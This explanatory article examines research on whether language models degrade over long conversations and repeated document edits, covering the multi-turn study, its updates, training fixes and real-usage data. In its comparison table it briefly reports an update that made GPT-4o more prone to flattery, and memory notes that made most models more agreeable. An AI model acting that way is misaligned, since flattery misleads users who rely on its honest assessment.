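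Fortune (2025) wrote that heavy reliance on AI "is associated with weaker critical thinking", which is close to the result. 404 Media's headline, *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition "Atrophied and Unprepared"*, went much further. The quoted words come from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues are summarizing Bainbridge's older argument about automation, not reporting a finding. The survey didn't test people's thinking or follow them over time, so it can't show that their minds have declined.

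It also gives no evidence about whether models get worse. But a reader who remembers only that Microsoft found AI and people making each other stupid could easily confuse it with the later study.

### The cases compared

| Case | What changed | Who was affected | Does it outlast the conversation? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Salesforce study, 2025 | The text in the context | One simulated conversation at a time | No | A new conversation starts without the old text |
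| Brain rot experiment, Xing and colleagues | The weights of copies of small models, which lost ability | Anyone using those copies | Yes | Partly by retraining, fully by returning to the original |
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI | The weights, which made flattery more likely | ChatGPT users who had the update | Yes | Yes, OpenAI restored the old version within days |
| GPT-4 in 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou | The version, with different guesses and formatting | Users of the June version | Yes | Only while the March version was available |
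| Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic | Settings, software and standing instructions | Users of Claude Code and related tools | Yes, except for the bug, which lasted one session | Yes, Anthropic reversed all three changes |
| Memory profiles, Jain and colleagues | Notes about a user, which made most models more agreeable | That user | Yes, while the notes exist | Yes, by deleting the notes or turning memory off |
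| Survey of 319 workers, Lee and colleagues | Nothing in a model; people reported on their own thinking | Not applicable | Not measured | Not applicable |

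## Whether the finding holds for newer models and real users

The newer models available by February 2026 also did worse in long conversations, though the drop was somewhat smaller than for the models in the study. Tests later in 2026 found the effect too, but it was weaker. There is less evidence about real users, and it comes from records of their chats rather than an experiment.

### The researchers' own update

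On 28 February 2026, five days after RBC-Ukraine's article, The Decoder published a second story, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. According to the article, Philippe Laban and colleagues had rerun the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The article's summary line, as reposted by Provenance Brief, names GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and on the Python tasks some models lost only 10% to 20%.

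The 39% was an average over models and tasks, so the 33% is almost certainly an average too, and some losses must have been larger. The headline's "up to" makes 33% sound like the worst result.

The improvement may also be smaller than six points. The 39% includes several small, weak models. Among the original fifteen, Llama 4 Scout, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each lost only about 34%, so the newer models hardly beat the best of the old ones. The baseline may also differ. The original figure compares SHARDED with FULL, which gives the original instruction in one message, while The Decoder describes the new figure as a comparison with CONCAT, which joins the reworded pieces into one message. Against CONCAT, the original fifteen models lost about 36%, so if the new figure uses that baseline, the gain is about three points.

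Python is a clearer success. The average loss on the Code tasks was 29% in the original results, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost 16%, was the only model to lose less than 20%.

All of this comes from a short news item that credits a post on X and gives no scores for individual models. The final ICLR version of the paper still reports only the original fifteen models, so a reader can't check whether GPT-5.2 did better than Claude 4.6, or whether the models had become more consistent. Still, the February headlines turned out to be roughly right to describe the weakness in the present tense, although neither Windows Central nor RBC-Ukraine cited any test of a current model.

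### Later models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) checked 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same test on all the models, fitted a trend line, and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth of the effect or less remained. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had become stronger.

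Models' trouble with multi-turn instructions is in the weakened group. If that entry refers to the 39% drop, the remaining loss would be more than about 8%, and possibly much more. Anyone who quoted 39% for the models of autumn 2026 was probably overstating a problem that still existed.

One of the findings that no longer hold is that models overlook facts in the middle of long texts. Laban and colleagues saw something similar in their summary task, where models neglected documents from the middle turns. That part of the explanation may no longer apply to the newest models, though a conversation isn't quite the same as one long text.

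In September 2026, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* reported a "widespread" gap between single-turn and multi-turn results in systems that look up documents before they answer. These systems also became much less reliable over several turns, which matches the original study's main result, though in a different kind of product.

### Training models to wait

A better model isn't necessarily better at following a request spread over several messages. According to *ICPO* (2026), standard reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely, improves performance only when the whole request comes in one message. It favors confident, uniform answers, which suit a complete problem but not an ambiguous one.

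*ICPO* adds incomplete requests to training and adjusts the reward to the kind of request. This raised multi-turn performance by 75% on average and kept single-turn performance intact. A relative gain of that size would take a model from 40 points to 70, for example, so it doesn't necessarily close the gap between multi-turn and single-turn performance.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for answering correctly and for not answering when it doesn't know enough. Training starts with short conversations because in conversations of five or more turns, an untrained model rarely reaches the right answer and so gets almost no rewards to learn from.

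*Found in Conversation*, a training method by Chen and colleagues, brought small models to at least 92% of their single-turn performance. In the middle turns of a conversation, the model practices replies that put off the answer. In the last turn, it learns to answer as it would have if the whole request had come in one message. Llama 3.1 8B's score on gradually revealed tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the practice replies for the middle turns, and to 70.1% when Llama wrote its own.

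Chen and colleagues call the problem "largely closeable". They also point out that with only about 100 instructions per task, the tests can't detect small differences. A company that wanted to use such a method would have to consider users who would rather get a quick draft than be asked for more details.

Warning a model in advance helps much less. In the original study, Laban and colleagues added a note to the model's standing instructions saying that the conversation would probably take several turns and that details would be missing at first. This raised scores by about 1%.

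### Conversations with real people

According to The Decoder, Laban suspects that losses in real use are larger than 33%, because the simulated users were simple and real people change their minds. The 2026 experiment in which a simulated user proposed changes and then withdrew them supports the second point, but it didn't involve real people either.

Some evidence on real conversations comes from usage data that Anthropic opened to outside researchers. Yijia Shao and four colleagues at Stanford analyzed 249,834 conversations. Illingworth (2026) reports in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* that they found friction in 49.7% of them. Users caused friction in 19.4%, mostly by not saying enough, and the model caused it in 38.6%. Illingworth writes that the two most often went wrong together, when the user asked vaguely, the model guessed, and both built on the guess.

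That closely matches the pattern in the simulated conversations, and it is the best sign so far that the simulation captured something real. It also suggests that incomplete requests are often part of the problem, but so are models that fill the gaps with guesses.

Real users reacted differently from the simulated user, which rarely objected to a mistake. Real people actively tried to fix mistakes 78.7% of the time, and challenging the model's reasoning was productive in 81.5% of cases. The abstract's claim that models "get lost and do not recover" probably overstates the problem when the user notices a mistake and objects. It is hard to tell by how much, because a productive exchange may still end in a wrong answer, and the people who challenge a model may be the ones who know the subject.

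Illingworth adds that rewriting the prompt doesn't fix a broken conversation. That may be because people rewrote their requests in the same chat, where the model's earlier replies were still in the context. If so, his point doesn't contradict the advice to put all the requirements into one message and start again.

The 49.7% doesn't show that chatbots get worse as people talk to them. A conversation can break down in its first exchange, and none of these figures compares early answers with late ones.

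### Editing one document twenty times

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) tested what happens to a document when a user has a model make one edit after another without checking the results. Laban and Neville also worked on the conversation study. The new study tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

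To measure damage without hiring experts, the researchers used edits that a second instruction can undo. For example, they asked the model to split the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit, into a separate file for each expense category, then to merge the files in order of date. If the model does both perfectly, the result is the original document. They chained ten of these round trips, 20 edits in all, and compared the document with the original after each round trip.

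For every field they wrote a program that scores how much of the meaning survives, from 0 to 100. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms doesn't. These are the scores of seven of the models:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
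| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. Python files were the exception, since 17 of the 19 models preserved them without loss.

Most of the damage came in sudden drops, not the slow, steady decay that the averages suggest. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points account for about 80% of the total loss. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of the runs had at least one such drop within 20 edits. In the best models, most of the loss came from content that was still there but wrong, which is harder for a user to spot than missing text. The loss of "25% of content" therefore doesn't mean that a typical document was missing a quarter of its text.

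#### Why this isn't the same effect

In the conversation study, the request was incomplete at first, and the model's earlier replies stayed in its context. In the document study, every instruction was complete, and each edit took place in a separate session, where the model received the files and one instruction. Only the document carried over from one session to the next, with any errors it had picked up.

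Starting a new conversation, the usual remedy for a muddled one, was therefore already part of the experiment and didn't prevent the loss. To recover what was lost, a user needs an earlier copy of the file.

Errors seem to have built up in the document while the model worked as well as before. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the tenth. If the model itself had been deteriorating, the losses would more likely have grown. This isn't conclusive, because the later round trips repeated earlier types of edit and an already damaged document has less left to damage.

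Models did score lower after more edits. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60, and none of the models they tested leveled off. The experiment therefore supports a warning about long chains of unchecked work, but it did not test increasingly long conversations between a user and a chatbot.

### Microsoft's follow-up note

After the document study attracted attention, the three researchers behind it published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the test as a diagnostic tool and "not a measure of overall model capability, task success, or user outcomes". They add that it covers work with little human checking between steps, and that many companies use AI with more oversight.

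The note gives a loss of roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits for strong models, while the paper gives 25%. The figures are compatible because the 25% is the average of the three best models, and the range matches the five best, from Gemini 3.1 Pro (19%) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (34%). These figures measure damage to a document, whereas the 33% in the February update is a difference in scores between two ways of giving a task.

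Microsoft sells AI tools for office work, so it has a commercial interest in a milder reading of the results. Still, the limits described in the note are fair, and the paper already contained some of them. The note is less convincing when it says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools, because it gives no measurements. In the paper's own test, models with basic tools for handling files and running code did worse than models without them, by 6 points on average. The authors say in both the note and the paper that this simple setup doesn't represent the best available systems.

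Journalists also didn't have to exaggerate to make the result sound dramatic. The researchers themselves chose the title *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which gives no hint of a stress test.

The sentence about overall capability would fit the conversation study just as well. Laban and colleagues included a similar warning, but in the ICLR version it appears in an ethics statement on page 10. Reporters can find a separate plain-language note much more easily, though such a note usually appears after the first headlines.

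Neville also discussed this line of research in Microsoft Research's *What AI gets wrong and what failure teaches us* (2026), a podcast from October. The episode's description refers to "surprising failures" that make it hard for AI to handle complexity. This describes a limit on what models can do and does not suggest that they are declining.

### How far "the longer you talk" holds up

The best case for the Windows Central headline is practical, because someone who explains a complicated job bit by bit will, on average, get a worse result than someone who explains it all at once. This was true of the models of early 2025 and early 2026, and was apparently still true, to a lesser degree, in autumn 2026.

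Length also has more support in the original paper than the researchers' summary of it suggests. Laban and colleagues concluded that splitting their 31 tasks across more than two messages made little difference, but their chart shows a further decline, at least for GPT-4o:

| Number of messages | GPT-4o: 90th percentile | GPT-4o: 10th percentile | GPT-4o: unreliability | GPT-4o-mini: unreliability |
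|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 19 | 32 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 49 | 45 |
| 4 | 91 | 26 | 65 | 58 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 71 | 56 |

Results worsened most between one message and two. Between two messages and eight, GPT-4o's bad runs got even worse, and its 10th percentile score fell by half. Its good runs stayed about as good, so a user who sent eight messages could still get an excellent answer but was more likely to get a terrible one. For GPT-4o-mini, unreliability peaked at 65 with three messages and then varied without a clear trend.

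The researchers used only instructions with eight pieces, which are harder than the usual three to five. They say this may have made the drop at two messages unusually large and left less room for a decline after that. They expect a mix of simpler and harder tasks to produce a more gradual curve, but then they couldn't separate the effect of more messages from that of harder tasks.

The claim that chatbots get dumber "the longer you talk" is partly right when users split the requirements of one task into more and more pieces, but it isn't a general rule about long chats.

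Nothing in the newer results points to a lasting decline. In the document study, the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, in versions released 16 months apart. The loss in gradually revealed tasks has also shrunk, though more slowly. Models improved on both tests while hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots.
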